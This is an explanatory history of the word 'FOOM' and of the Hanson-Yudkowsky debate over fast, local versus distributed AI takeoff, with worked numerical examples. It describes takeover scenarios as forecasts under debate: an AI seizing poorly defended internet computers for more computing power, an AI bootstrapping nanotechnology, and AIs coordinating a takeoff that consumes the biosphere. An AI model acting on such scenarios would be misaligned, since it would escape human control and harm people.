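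The definition doesn't name a cause either. It refers readers to the material on seed AI, but "a mind" could also be a human brain running on a computer. In the Institute's broader description of the Singularity, reproduced in the blog post *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), smarter-than-human intelligence might come from enhancing the brain, from linking brains directly to computers or from AI, in "the next few years or decades". That timeframe is for when the change might begin, and the passage doesn't give a speed for what follows.

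### The words in circulation before the 2008 debate

From 2000 the Institute's circle had its own mailing list, SL4, named after the highest level on a scale Yudkowsky had devised for how shocking people find ideas about the future. List members could discuss a very fast takeoff without using the word "takeoff". In January 2002, for example, Broderick sent the list a repost of *Paths to the Singularity*, in which Clemmensen describes an extremely rapid rise without calling it that.

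The paper also shows that people who expected a similarly rapid takeoff could draw opposite conclusions from it. Clemmensen saw no point in delaying the Singularity to design a good superintelligence. He argued that another group would get there first, or that the entity would turn out good or bad whatever its designers had done. He thought it best to hurry, since the entity could discover within an hour whatever humanity could discover in the next five years. Yudkowsky concluded that the work on Friendliness had to come before the takeoff. They disagreed about whether the goals people give an AI survive its growth, and the speed of the takeoff doesn't settle that.

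Other people took up Yudkowsky's term "seed AI" without accepting his view that such a machine would improve itself in a hard takeoff. A blog post of August 2007, *The assumption of seed AI is this*, gives the assumption as the belief that a sufficiently intelligent program can "gradually improve itself". The blogger did expect an AI to acquire superhuman knowledge quickly once it could make sense of human text such as Wikipedia, but by reading what people had already written rather than by rewriting its own code.

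The AI researcher Ben Goertzel knew the Institute's vocabulary early, since his praise for *Creating Friendly AI* appears at the front of the reissue. LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* later linked to his "Hard take off Hypothesis". It also linked to "The Age of Virtuous Machines" by J. Storrs Hall, president of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. The list of links gives no dates, so it doesn't show that either man wrote about takeoff before 2008.

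Kurzweil published the Institute's work without sharing its forecast. His website carried *What is Friendly AI?* in 2001, but in 2005 Vinge still classed Kurzweil's forecast as soft. Yudkowsky's passage on Eurisko links to Bostrom's work on existential risks, which shows that Yudkowsky drew on Bostrom for the danger, but not that they agreed on the speed of takeoff.

Yudkowsky continued to argue for a fast rise without always using the term. In a chapter on AI and global risk, written around 2006, he warned that an AI might increase in intelligence "extremely fast". He gave recursive self-improvement as the obvious reason and cited Good's 1965 paper, but he didn't set a limit of days or hours in the warning. In December 2008 he used the phrase again, as the title of a post in his debate with Hanson. The post, "Hard Takeoff", is listed in the contents of Hanson and Yudkowsky's ebook.

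## What FOOM meant in 2008 and where it came from

By 2 December 2008, when Yudkowsky published the post "Hard Takeoff", he and Hanson were also using the word "FOOM" for the same event. In their debate on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, an AI that rapidly passed human level would "go FOOM". The word imitates the sound of an explosion or a sudden burst of flame, like the noises printed in capitals in comic books.

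Yudkowsky uses FOOM throughout *Hard Takeoff* (2008) without mentioning where he got the word, and some readers tried to work it out in the comments. One asked whether it was an acronym. Another found it defined on the dictionary site Wordnik as "the sound of a muffled explosion", and objected that the explosion Yudkowsky meant presumably wouldn't be muffled. Others suggested shaving foam, or Lewis Carroll's Boojum, which makes people "softly and suddenly vanish away".

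### The earliest known uses

The oldest uses of "FOOM" found so far come from a few days in November 2008. On 18 November, Yudkowsky and Hanson were still using the term "hard takeoff". Yudkowsky wrote that he might describe the concept in more detail but was "hardly its inventor", and credited Good. Hanson replied that earlier descriptions were "pretty hand-wavy" by the standards of economics, and asked for the best available version so he could criticise it.

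Yudkowsky's first known use of FOOM is in a comment about the origin of life, not AI, on a post Hanson published the next day. He was arguing that nobody could have predicted the dawn of life by comparing it with earlier events, though someone who understood atoms might have worked out what a self-copying pattern would do. In brackets he added "Life Go FOOM". Life took billions of years to get from the first replicators to modern cells, so the word can't mean "within weeks" here. The origin of life resembles his AI scenario in that a tiny starting point, "a small handful of atoms" as he had put it in a post that day, ends up determining what happens everywhere else.

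Hanson's post "AI Go Foom" is from about the same time. The ebook of the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate dates it to 10 November, which must be wrong, because the post opens with a passage Hanson wrote on 18 November and a remark that the passage "didn't prod a response". It probably appeared between then and 22 November, when a companion post, "Emulations Go Foom", followed. It is unclear whether "AI Go Foom" came before or after Yudkowsky's comment. The two phrases share a deliberately clumsy grammar, so probably one man was echoing the other, or both were echoing something older.

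The debate borrowed the word "foom", which was already a sound effect, but it is still unclear whether anyone had applied it to AI before November 2008. Neither man explained it when he used it. This is weak evidence that regular readers had seen it before, because a sound effect needs little explaining. An earlier example could well turn up in the SL4 archive or in older posts and comments on Overcoming Bias. For now, the debate can safely be credited only with defining the word in writing and bringing it to a much larger audience.

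### The claim Hanson set out to dispute

Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's case in "AI Go Foom" because Yudkowsky had not done so himself. The word "foom" appears only in the post's title, so readers have to infer its meaning from the argument.

Hanson's version starts from the fact that a machine intelligence can rewrite all its source code and redesign its hardware, whereas people understand their brains so poorly that they mostly change themselves by thinking new thoughts. A mind without arbitrary limits that concentrates on improving itself can probably keep improving indefinitely, slowly while it is stupid and faster as it gets smarter. Other things being equal, it therefore grows faster than a human brain, and a system that grows faster eventually wins, however far behind it starts. If the advantage is large enough, a single computer could go "in a few days" from below human intelligence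 to being able to take over the world.

A machine with a higher growth rate than people will eventually overtake them, but not necessarily soon. Suppose a machine starts with a thousandth of human ability and improves by 10 per cent a year while people improve by 5 per cent. It needs nearly 150 years to catch up. Catching up within a few days would require an enormous advantage, which Hanson doubted a machine would have. On 18 November he had put the chance of a hand-coded AI changing "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 per cent. He took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10 per cent.

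Yudkowsky answered with a different argument, which he said he had written in a rush. If a labourer pushes a wheelbarrow at constant speed, a graph of its position is a straight line. If its speed is instead proportional to how far it has already gone, the graph is an exponential curve. Yudkowsky wanted to add the same kind of feedback to the history of intelligence, in which evolution had improved brains and brains had advanced science. He argued that if you fit a reasonable curve to that history and then let the product improve the process that makes it, the result is "either flat (below a certain threshold) or FOOM (above that threshold)". Hanson replied that everything then depended on which innovations raise the rate of growth and which only raise output once, a question economists had studied closely.

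Hanson also used the word for his own scenario. According to *[SEQ RERUN] Emulations Go Foom*, his post of 22 November described the form of intelligence takeoff he considered most likely. It involved whole brain emulations, which are running copies of human brains, and he expected these to arrive before hand-coded AI. So his foom didn't require a machine written from scratch that then rewrote itself. It probably didn't require one AI to overpower everybody else either, given the odds he had put on that four days earlier.

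### Yudkowsky's definition

The fullest definition is at the start of Yudkowsky's post "Recursive Self-Improvement", which *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* dates to 1 December 2008. He expected that at some point in the development of AI there would be "a fast, local increase in capability", and gave "AI go FOOM" as the name for it. He then spelled out two parts of the claim:

- **Timescale.** "Fast" means weeks or hours, as opposed to years or decades.
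- **Power.** "FOOM" means "way the hell smarter than anything else around". The AI could produce in a short time technology that would take people decades, probably including full-scale molecular nanotechnology, which it might begin by ordering custom proteins over the internet with a 72-hour turnaround.

Yudkowsky did not use FOOM to mean a "little Einstein" that was clever but could do little without robot hands. He left "local" for a later post, noting that most critics objected to "fast" while Hanson objected to "local".

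This definition, like Vinge's, leaves out takeoffs lasting months, so one that took six months would fall between the two ends of Yudkowsky's scale. A three-week takeoff would count as a FOOM but would be several times too long for Vinge's hard takeoff, which lasts perhaps less than 100 hours.

The time limit also applies only to the AI's rise, not to what it does afterwards. When a commenter pointed to limits on what any mind can compute or learn, Yudkowsky replied that very high limits would make no difference. He said he would consider his prediction confirmed if an AI built its own nanotechnology and went off to dismantle Proxima Centauri. Another reader pointed out that the trip there would take longer than a few weeks.

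### The "soft takeoff keyhole"

Yudkowsky's example of recursion in the same post is an AI whose task is to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. At first this is an ordinary programming problem, like writing a chess program. But the AI uses such an algorithm itself, so once it finds a better one, it can install it and think better from then on.

Hal Finney asked what "better" would mean here. An algorithm might store memories more efficiently but retrieve them less well. As a professional programmer, he also knew few standard algorithms he could expect to improve much. Yudkowsky answered that a reasonably sophisticated AI would know which of its other tasks relied on the memory system and could judge a change by its effect on those tasks. He conceded that without that understanding, the AI would have trouble rewriting itself and human programmers would do most of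 the work.

Yudkowsky compared recursion with a bond. An investor who spends the interest has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. An investor who reinvests it gets compound growth. He also gave two cases where recursion produced almost no growth. A compiler that optimises programs can optimise itself once, perhaps running 50 per cent faster, but gains nothing from doing it again. Eurisko improved some of its own rules, and those rules made a few more improvements before the process died out.

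From this he concluded that a self-improving system should "either flatline or blow up". He thought a gradual rise would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns to get through "the extremely narrow soft takeoff keyhole". In 2001 he had contrasted a hard takeoff with a "slow" one, but he now used Vinge's term "soft takeoff" for progress at a pace people would find natural.

The keyhole follows from the threshold argument Yudkowsky made in 1998. A small calculation shows how sharply the outcomes differ, using illustrative numbers that don't come from him or from any real system. An AI begins with 100 improvements to itself, and each one leads on average to 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 more in the next round.

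| Further improvements from each one | Found in round 10 | Found in round 50 | Found in round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35 | Fewer than 1 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 259 | About 11,700 | About 1.4 million |

At a strength of 1.1, the AI soon finds more in one round than it found in the first 49 rounds combined. Only a strength of almost exactly 1.0 gives a steady rise.

The width of the keyhole, however, depends on how long a round takes. Suppose a takeoff counts as soft if the rate of improvement doubles every one to ten years. If a round takes a week, the feedback strength has to stay between about 1.001 and 1.013, which is a very narrow range. If a round takes a year, because it needs new chips or long experiments, the feedback strength can be anywhere from about 1.07 to 2.

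The table also keeps the strength fixed, but Yudkowsky thought a real AI's progress would be full of jumps and bottlenecks, with feedback magnifying each one. For its takeoff to stay soft, an AI would have to remain inside the band from human level to far beyond it. He mocked the idea that diminishing returns would have "bumps and rough patches in exactly the right places" to keep the rise smooth.

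### Objections to the keyhole

Phil Goetz, a regular commenter, called the keyhole the most important and controversial claim in "Recursive Self-Improvement". He found it convincing only if nothing in the process resisted growth. He argued that research within one field tends to need exponentially more resources for the same yearly progress, as chip-making did, and that an AI studying how to improve itself would be working in one field. Yudkowsky thought that the record of evolution nearly excluded strong diminishing returns. He had noted in the post that human brains are only about three times larger than expected for a primate of our size, and the step up from chimpanzees did not take a hundred times the computing power. He asked why the AI wouldn't "just stomp on the mechanism" behind other kinds of resistance, such as bureaucracy.

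Goetz also wanted equations with specific numbers. Yudkowsky refused because he didn't believe mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff. Goetz replied that someone who can't make quantitative predictions has no business saying that a foom might last an hour or a day but not six months. Yudkowsky compared the problem to the asteroid Apophis. Its exact path is hard to predict, but one can still estimate the size of the region of space it would have to pass through to hit the Earth. Similarly, he was claiming only that an AI would miss "the human timescale keyhole", because people are used to a small part of a vast range of possible speeds, and an AI would most likely be far slower or far faster.

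This argument works if the AI's speed is unrelated to ours. One commenter pointed out that at the start it isn't, because people do all the early work of improving the AI, possibly for many years, and for some time afterwards it depends on the human economy to make its parts. Its pace therefore begins inside the keyhole, and anyone making the argument has to explain how quickly it leaves. Another reader complained of a false dichotomy, since compound growth can happen at any rate and its equation has no line between fast and slow. That is true of the bond, where reinvestment at 1 per cent is just as recursive as reinvestment at 50 per cent. But Yudkowsky's "flat or FOOM" depends on the threshold, which the bond example doesn't contain.

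### Other sources of a sudden jump

Yudkowsky called recursive self-improvement the biggest but not the only reason to expect "a 'hard takeoff' aka 'AI go FOOM'". In *Hard Takeoff* he imagined an AI that runs on a thousand processors and needs another fifty years to make the changes it has already planned. It then gets more computing power by taking over the poorly defended computers on the internet, or by selling a profitable service and renting more machines. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times faster, he wrote, that would be "quite a speedup".

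On those figures the fifty years become five, which isn't a FOOM. His argument needed the extra computing power to do more than shorten the time, and he compared the AI to a pile of uranium. Adding uranium doesn't change what each neutron does, but it gives the neutron more chances to split another atom, so a chain reaction that was dying out can run away. Likewise, each improvement the AI makes now benefits a system 10,000 times larger, which makes it more likely to lead to others. More hardware could therefore move the AI from 0.9 to 1.1 in the table.

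He also thought a few final changes might turn a mediocre design into an extraordinary one, as may have happened between the ancestors humans share with chimpanzees and modern people. He said the comparison only lightly suggested this, because many small changes could have added up over those several million years. He expected the largest jump, "the real FOOM", when the AI could do research in AI theory and rewrite the standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, as well as its own code.

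One reader took "hard takeoff" to mean "foom without warning", and reasoned that if a foom had to wait for an AI that could rewrite a textbook, people might have years or decades of warning first. In this usage a foom is just a fast rise, and a hard takeoff is a fast rise that nobody sees coming, much as Vinge had defined it in 2005. Yudkowsky treated the two as the same thing and didn't define either by whether people had warning.

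### What FOOM added to "hard takeoff"

Yudkowsky's 2001 definition had a starting level, an endpoint and a limit of days or hours. The 2008 definition allows weeks, drops the starting level and adds the word "local". In 2001 the yardstick for the result was the gap between humans and chimpanzees, whereas a FOOM leaves one AI far ahead of "anything else around", including other AIs.

Suppose a thousand AIs in different countries went from human level to superintelligence over the same weekend. Each would meet the 2001 definition of a hard takeoff, but none would have gone FOOM in the sense of December 2008, because each would have 999 equals. FOOM also meant that one AI would outgrow all the others, which was the point Hanson disputed most and which Vinge's "hard takeoff" had left open. Anyone who used the phrase "AI go FOOM" was therefore describing Yudkowsky's full forecast.

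The debate took its name from the word. Hanson titled a later post *Foom Debate, Again*, and Kaj Sotala titled his 2012 analysis of the exchange *A summary of the Hanson-Yudkowsky FOOM debate*. MIRI reprinted both in its 2013 ebook, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, where Sotala's chapter became "AI-Foom Debate Summary". The book's title established the hyphenated form, which is now the standard name for the exchange.

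The book also gave many readers their definition. In the foreword and on the download page, MIRI introduces the book as a debate about whether an AI with general intelligence could rapidly make itself more capable, and offers "foom" as another word for that. This definition includes the speed and the self-improvement but omits the single AI that outstrips everyone, which by Yudkowsky's own account was the part Hanson rejected. A wiki page on the debate, created by Wei Dai, equates "FOOM" with "hard AI takeoff". Someone who learned the word from either source could believe in a foom and still agree with Hanson.

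## Local or distributed takeoff in the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

In a local takeoff, one project or system pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. In a distributed takeoff, many people, firms or machines share the gains and grow together. In their debate, which began with a company Hanson had made up, Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff and Hanson a distributed one. Hanson expected machine intelligence to make the world economy grow far faster than it ever had, but he doubted that one project could take most of that growth.

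### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson described the company in "Fund UberTool?", a post of 12 November 2008. He noted that people use tools to improve other tools, and that sometimes tool A helps to improve B, B helps to improve C, and C helps to improve A, so the whole set can get better in a burst. He wrote that such bursts usually run out quickly, and counted at most three in human history that were strong and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

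He then asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist considering a firm called UberTool. The firm has found a set of tools that improve one another, and it plans to spend millions pushing them through such a burst. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the main improvements for its own toolmakers. Once its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries, it will do so and, in effect, take over the world. The payoff would be so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify investing. Hanson asks what it would take to convince an investor that the chance is even that big.

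UberTool has the same feedback loop as Yudkowsky's self-improving AI and keeps it inside one organisation. Because it needs no AI, Hanson could ask how often such a plan had worked in the past. Yudkowsky answered that the firm would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of animal or human brains. He thought farming, which Hanson counted as one of the great innovations, set too low a standard. He would also distrust an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows, because people who believed in such a plan wouldn't act like that.

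Hanson's real-life test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In a 1962 paper, Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and he led a skilled team that worked on the idea for years. In 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, but he saw very early that computers could help improve computers, and he knew in some detail what the tools would look like. If such a head start could let a small group displace everyone else, his group had a good chance.

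Engelbart's team came nowhere near becoming an UberTool. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the group dispersed. Hanson observed that the team's tools didn't seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. He doubted that seeing a demonstration of modern software at the time would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Hanson asked why a small team of AIs, or a single AI, should seem more plausible than UberTool.

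The comparison baffled Yudkowsky until he read the opening of Engelbart's paper and saw that Engelbart had wanted computers to make their users more intelligent. In his post of 26 November, Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart had overestimated how much more intelligent they could make people. Suppose Engelbart thought that fighting with a typewriter took up ten times as much of a writer's mental effort as it really did. A word processor that he expected to make writers 20 per cent more productive would then make them only 2 per cent more productive, because it can't think of better sentences for them.

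Engelbart's team also depended on other people's research. If a group creates 1 per cent of the progress it uses, making its own work 50 per cent better speeds up that progress by only 0.5 per cent. Yudkowsky compared this to a pile of uranium in which only 1 per cent of the metal can take part in the chain reaction. For a concentrated FOOM, a project has to bring in-house as many as possible of the processes that drive its progress. He thought an AI might do this by taking over more and more of the intellectual work that Engelbart had to leave to thousands of outside engineers.

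Engelbart's failure is therefore good evidence that using tools to build better tools doesn't lead to runaway improvement while human minds stay the same, and Yudkowsky agreed. It is much weaker evidence about a process in which the mind itself improves. But Hanson's point about small insights still applies to that case. If making an AI more intelligent takes thousands of separate discoveries, an isolated AI has to make all of them itself, while its rivals can share the work.

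### Hanson's case for a distributed takeoff

Hanson based his expectations of takeoff speed on the history of growth. He saw long periods of steady growth, interrupted four times by much faster growth that began with little warning: with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He expected another transition, probably within a century. It would take a few years at most, and afterwards the economy would double every week to every month. He put the chance that the series wouldn't continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

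Yudkowsky thought this method broke down when the causes of growth changed. Engineers whose brains all run at the same speed have produced every improvement in computer chips so far, so he argued that the past trend can't predict what engineers who think a million times faster would do. He also thought growth rates measured the wrong thing. If a new kind of wolf used 10 per cent more energy but was 20 per cent better at hunting, it might replace the old kind even as the number of wolves the land could support fell. Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his ideas to the historical record, he hoped there was some other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky answered, as he later did to Goetz, that his claims were only rough and needed less data.

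Growth rates indicate how fast the next transition may be, but not who will gain from it. On 16 November, Hanson addressed who would gain by listing factors that determine how far the best competitor in a race gets ahead of the others. Leads are larger when each win makes the next one easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. They are smaller when firms need each other's products or share standards, and when information leaks.

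Hanson argued that pioneers' leads had become smaller over time. Today's form of life seems to have eliminated all trace of any other on Earth, and humans left the other primates far behind, but the gap was much narrower with farming and industry. He attributed this mainly to leaks, since people could copy a neighbour's crops or machines but chimpanzees couldn't copy a human brain. He thought that AI, too, would arrive in a world where information leaks easily.

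Two of these transitions had overwhelming winners and two did not. This is a small sample, and the forecast depends on which pair AI resembles. Competitors will copy AI if it is like industry, but perhaps they can't if it is like the human brain.

Hanson also drew on his 1999 essay. "Dreams of Autarky" argued that futurists tend to picture small, self-sufficient groups, perhaps because people evolved in largely independent tribes. They imagine space colonies that supply nearly all their own materials and energy, though a colony under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to build and hardly anyone wants one. They imagine a single machine that can make almost anything and also handles its own quality control, waste and errors, and some imagine a computer program that needs as little from its surroundings as a person does. In the real economy, even a small advance depends on work done all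 over the world. Small isolated groups are getting more capable, but small groups that trade are still far more capable.

Hanson applied this to intelligence. He expected software to improve slowly, in many specialised parts that would together be much smarter than people long before any one part could pass for a human in conversation. No single part could then improve much faster than the rest, because each would need the others.

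Yudkowsky answered with an example from computing. Sending information costs almost nothing, and specialised hardware can do many tasks faster, yet a typical computer does its own calculations instead of sending them to distant specialised machines. He thought nanotechnology factories might work the same way. Hanson accepted that automation would increase, but pointed out that a highly automated factory doesn't have to make everything itself, since different groups could automate different stages and ship the results to each other.

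### Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff

Yudkowsky used the arrival of life and of human brains as precedents too, but he thought they were the right ones for AI. His post "The First World Takeover" describes the universe before life as a place where nothing built on earlier success. A star that burned for an unusually long time didn't make the next star any better. Then a molecule that copied itself appeared, probably by accident. Some of the copies had errors, and the altered copies that happened to replicate better spread and produced new errors. Everything alive descends from that molecule. The first replicator had nothing to trade with, because nothing else was searching for better designs.

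Hanson said he agreed with everything important in this history, which makes a local takeoff conceivable. But the first replicator had no competitors, whereas a new AI would compete with people, firms and probably other AIs. Human brains are a closer comparison, because humans had rivals that were nearly as clever.

"Surprised by Brains" tells that story as a dialogue between two observers who have never seen an intelligence before. The Believer thinks the new hominids, with their language, will soon design machines far faster than evolution could. The Skeptic asks why chimpanzees wouldn't do the same, since they share 95 per cent of their genome with hominids and so should be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas. Even if chimpanzees are worse at everything, the Skeptic adds, both species should gain from trade by the law of comparative advantage. The Believer replies that explaining an idea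 to a chimpanzee would take more effort than anything the chimpanzee offered in return would be worth. The reader knows the Skeptic is wrong, even though the Skeptic's arguments sound reasonable.

Hanson answered that useful genetic information rarely crosses the boundary between species. When early humans happened to evolve a better brain, the innovation could spread only as humans themselves spread. Within the species, people could also imitate and talk to each other, so the first people to have an innovation gained much less from it. Hanson asked what similar barrier would stop future innovations from spreading.

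Yudkowsky thought the answer was obvious, because an AI's most important innovations would be changes to its own mind, and humans can't install better algorithms in their own cortex. Hanson replied that he had been waiting for Yudkowsky to argue this point clearly. He asked why, in a society with several AIs and perhaps emulated brains too, one AI's discoveries wouldn't soon reach the others, and why even an unfriendly AI wouldn't prefer trading on its discoveries to going to war.

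A few days later, Yudkowsky gave a short preview of his reasons:

- Insights matter more in AI than in nanotechnology, so the gaps between projects are likely to be larger.
- Different AI projects have very different designs, which makes it harder for them to use each other's improvements.
- Computers may already have plenty of spare power that nobody knows how to use, and an AI that learned how could advance very quickly.

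Yudkowsky used "insight" to mean knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. He argued that a project that understood something general about intelligence could apply it everywhere at once, and competitors might not be able to work it out from the finished product. Hanson agreed that some insights are very broad but thought most were narrow. Narrow insights are useful only as long as the problems they solve still matter, so he gave them less weight as a source of permanent advantage.

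Yudkowsky also argued that even if many AI projects kept pace with one another and traded their improvements, people still couldn't install those improvements in their own brains. The AIs might agree on a compromise among themselves, carry out a "synchronized takeoff" and consume the biosphere. People could therefore lose everything even if Hanson was right that the gains would spread among machines. A distributed takeoff is safer for humans only if they remain worth trading with or have some other protection.

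### How nanotechnology could localise growth

Yudkowsky worked out the effect of self-sufficiency most fully in "Total Nano Domination", his post of 27 November. Computers had improved computers for decades without giving any country a lasting lead, and he thought one reason was that every computer maker depended on others for parts, power and research. A nanotechnology factory might make its own parts and solar cells from nearby materials. Its owners could then expand without buying much from anyone.

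Yudkowsky was willing to believe in a gradual rise of nanotechnology in which no state got a sudden advantage, so he didn't conclude that the first country to build a self-replicating machine would take over the world. A machine might make 25, 50 or 90 per cent of its own parts before it could make all of them, so competitors would be only slightly behind at each stage. The leader would also have to design and debug its weapons, which takes time however cheap manufacturing is.

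He then added uploads to the same world. Suppose one country's uploaded researchers become good enough to work on their own software a day before anyone else's, and run at 10,000 times human speed. They do about a year of work in an hour, and use it to raise their speed to 100,000 times. In the next hour they do more than ten years of work, so a lead of one day is now worth centuries of research.

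Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't really believe in this scenario, because somebody would probably build an unFriendly AI on such powerful computers first. He used it to show why races become less stable when competitors do both production and research in-house. With ordinary technology, a 50 per cent improvement in the laboratory still requires a new factory, and most such improvements never reach the market. In the upload scenario, a 50 per cent gain in speed would immediately speed up the search for the next gain.

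Hanson asked whether "full-scale nanotech" meant completely automated production on one site, so cheap that it could double in much less than a day. The scenario depends mostly on that assumption. Yudkowsky said he was thinking less of production than of computers that already existed when the first uploads arrived. He had also acknowledged that if uploads came before powerful nanocomputers, they would run slowly at first and the earliest ones would give nobody a special advantage.

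### Emulation and Carl Shulman's reply

Hanson's own forecast is the debate's clearest example of fast growth that isn't local. In "Emulations Go Foom", he expected whole brain emulations to displace human workers and speed up the entire economy without any one firm taking over.

Hanson argued that few investors would pay a trillion dollars for a 1 per cent chance of producing the first brain emulation, but that dozens of groups would try once the price fell below a billion. Most would fail within a decade. When one of them produced a sane, cooperative emulation, investors would rush to fund its competitors. Hanson couldn't imagine many different ways of emulating a brain, so he thought the leader would be at most about a year ahead.

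The first emulations would probably cost more to run than a human worker. The project would then look for shortcuts and make them many times cheaper, quickly at first and more slowly as the easy savings ran out. Once the cost fell well below human wages, some project would start selling them, even at the risk that rivals would learn its secrets. The leader might make trillions, and its country might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. The economy would then settle into a much faster rate of growth.

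Yudkowsky thought emulations were only people "in silicon instead of carbon", so a scenario built on them was more of the same at higher speed. He summed up the difference with a joke: "Any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity." Hanson agreed, and concluded that most fooms might be slow and harmless unless someone gave a reason to think otherwise.

Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, thought emulation itself could produce a local takeoff. A firm has to find, train and pay each researcher it hires, but it could copy an emulated researcher it owned. It could emulate a few able people with the same aims and soon have millions of experts who shared those aims, where there had been thousands before. With enough computers, they would quickly make emulation cheaper, which would allow still more copies.

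Shulman described this with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the total research done so far, in researcher-years. The hardware, *h*, is the number of computers the project can use. The efficiency, *e*, is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run, and it rises with *s*. New knowledge arrives at a rate of *h* × *e*.

Suppose *e* is proportional to *s*. Knowledge then grows exponentially, and ten times the hardware makes it double ten times as often, so a project that had been doubling its knowledge every year would need only about five weeks. If *e* rises much less than *s*, growth slows over time. More hardware then takes the project through the same stages faster but doesn't prevent the slowdown. Shulman concluded that a large hardware base would cause an intelligence explosion, which also requires the returns to research to stay high. He had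 reason to think they would, because mere thousands of human researchers would still have been making good progress when emulations became cheap enough to replace them.

He thought governments would supply the hardware. Emulations could push most people's wages below what they need to live and upset the military balance, and he doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood this would leave the technology to a private company. If a private company did keep it, the company could sell music, games and books over the internet without revealing who had made them, and spend the proceeds on computers.

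Hanson called this a "basic economic confusion". Owning a profitable product makes a firm rich, but other rich firms can invest in research too. The owner also doesn't get its emulations' research for free, because it gives up the market wages they could earn elsewhere. Yudkowsky replied that the leader still bought its researchers "wholesale instead of retail". Hanson answered that if this were such an advantage, ordinary firms would join large cooperatives and buy everything from one another, but conglomerates are usually less efficient than smaller firms.

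Hanson's argument works if the owner can rent out its emulations at the full market price and lose nothing else by doing so. Shulman thought the leader would lose its secret, because others could learn how the emulations worked once it sold them. While only the leader knew how to make cheap emulations, each dollar it spent on research would achieve far more than a competitor's. As with AI, both arguments therefore depend on how long a leader can keep a valuable method to itself. Hanson expected leaks within months, while Shulman pointed to firms and armies that had kept secrets for longer.

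The two also disagreed about whether Hanson's emulation economy would be stable. Shulman described a million copies of a programmer, Alice, working for Google. When a new programming language makes their skills obsolete, they can no longer pay for the computers they run on, and Google replaces them. If the Alices would quietly accept this, a government could also make emulations obedient enough to conquer the world. If they wouldn't, they would probably take the wealth of the humans who owned everything. Hanson replied that hunters couldn't have foreseen how farming life would work, and farmers couldn't have foreseen how industrial life would work. Shulman's dilemma also leaves out the case in which emulations mostly obey the law but sometimes break it, as people do.

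### Speed and place in a worked example

An example with invented numbers separates the two questions. A project begins with 0.01 per cent of the world's research capacity, so the rest of the world has about 10,000 times as much. If the project keeps all its gains and doubles its capacity every month while the rest of the world stands still, it catches up in a little over 13 months. If its gains reach everyone immediately, the rest of the world's capacity doubles every month too. After a year the world has 4,096 times the research capacity it started with, but the project still has 0.01 per cent of it.

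Partial sharing gives results in between:

| Growth of the rest of the world | Time for the project to match it |
|---|---|
| None | 13 months |
| Half as fast as the project | 27 months |
| Nine-tenths as fast | 11 years |
| As fast as the project | Never |

In the case that takes 11 years, the project would in practice hit physical limits first, since 133 monthly doublings multiply its capacity by about 10<sup>40</sup>. If growth never stops, a project with even a little secrecy eventually wins, but with nearly complete sharing it doesn't win in any realistic time.

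The 13 months become 13 days if the project doubles every day, and 13 years if it doubles every year. The last row stays the same. A takeoff can therefore be very fast and distributed, as in Vinge's "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution", or slow and local. Clemmensen had used one word, "spike", to cover both speed and a small group.

The speed of growth does affect the value of a head start, though. If a project is a year ahead and capacity doubles every year, it has twice as much as its nearest rival. If capacity doubles every month, it has 4,096 times as much. This is a problem for Hanson, who thought the leading emulation project might be a year ahead and that the economy would later double every week to month. His forecast works if one firm can't grow at that pace alone, so that the fast growth comes only after emulations have spread to many firms. Shulman argued that a firm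 with enough computers could grow that fast by itself.

### "Transition inequality", "local", "global" and "distributed"

When Hanson and Yudkowsky first argued about whether a takeoff would be local or distributed, in June 2008, neither used a pair of opposing terms for it. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky's theory didn't address "transition inequality", meaning how much more some groups would gain from a transition than others. Yudkowsky had written only that a self-improving AI wouldn't be bound to cooperate with large societies of equals, and had called that a separate topic.

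Hanson had used "local" long before. "Dreams of Autarky" has a passage on visions of a "local singularity", in which sudden advances let one small group grow big enough to take over everything. The essay is dated September 1999, but Hanson last revised it in September 2001 and may have added the phrase as late as then. The passage contrasts this vision with a world in which everyone's progress relies on everyone else's, but it has no matching name for the alternative.

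The earliest text found so far with a pair of terms, "local" and "global", is a comment by Yudkowsky on Hanson's post of 16 November 2008. Hanson had titled his list of factors "Friendliness Factors". Yudkowsky complained that this was confusing, because a single very powerful AI could be perfectly Friendly in his sense. He thought the post should have been called "Local vs. Global Takeoff".

By 2013 Yudkowsky was using "distributed", as in the section of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) headed "Local versus Distributed Intelligence Explosions". Whether or not he chose the word for this reason, it avoids an ambiguity in "global", which can mean that the whole world takes part in a takeoff or that the takeoff affects the whole world. A local takeoff as Yudkowsky imagined it would certainly be global in its effects.

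"Local" can also mislead, because the computers could be on every continent as long as one system controlled them, as with Clemmensen's >Web. Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement" that outgrows human society. He suggested keeping "FOOM" for things that are very fast from the speaker's point of view. He wrote that humanity had gone FOOM compared with the rest of the biosphere, but that this doesn't seem ridiculously fast to humans.

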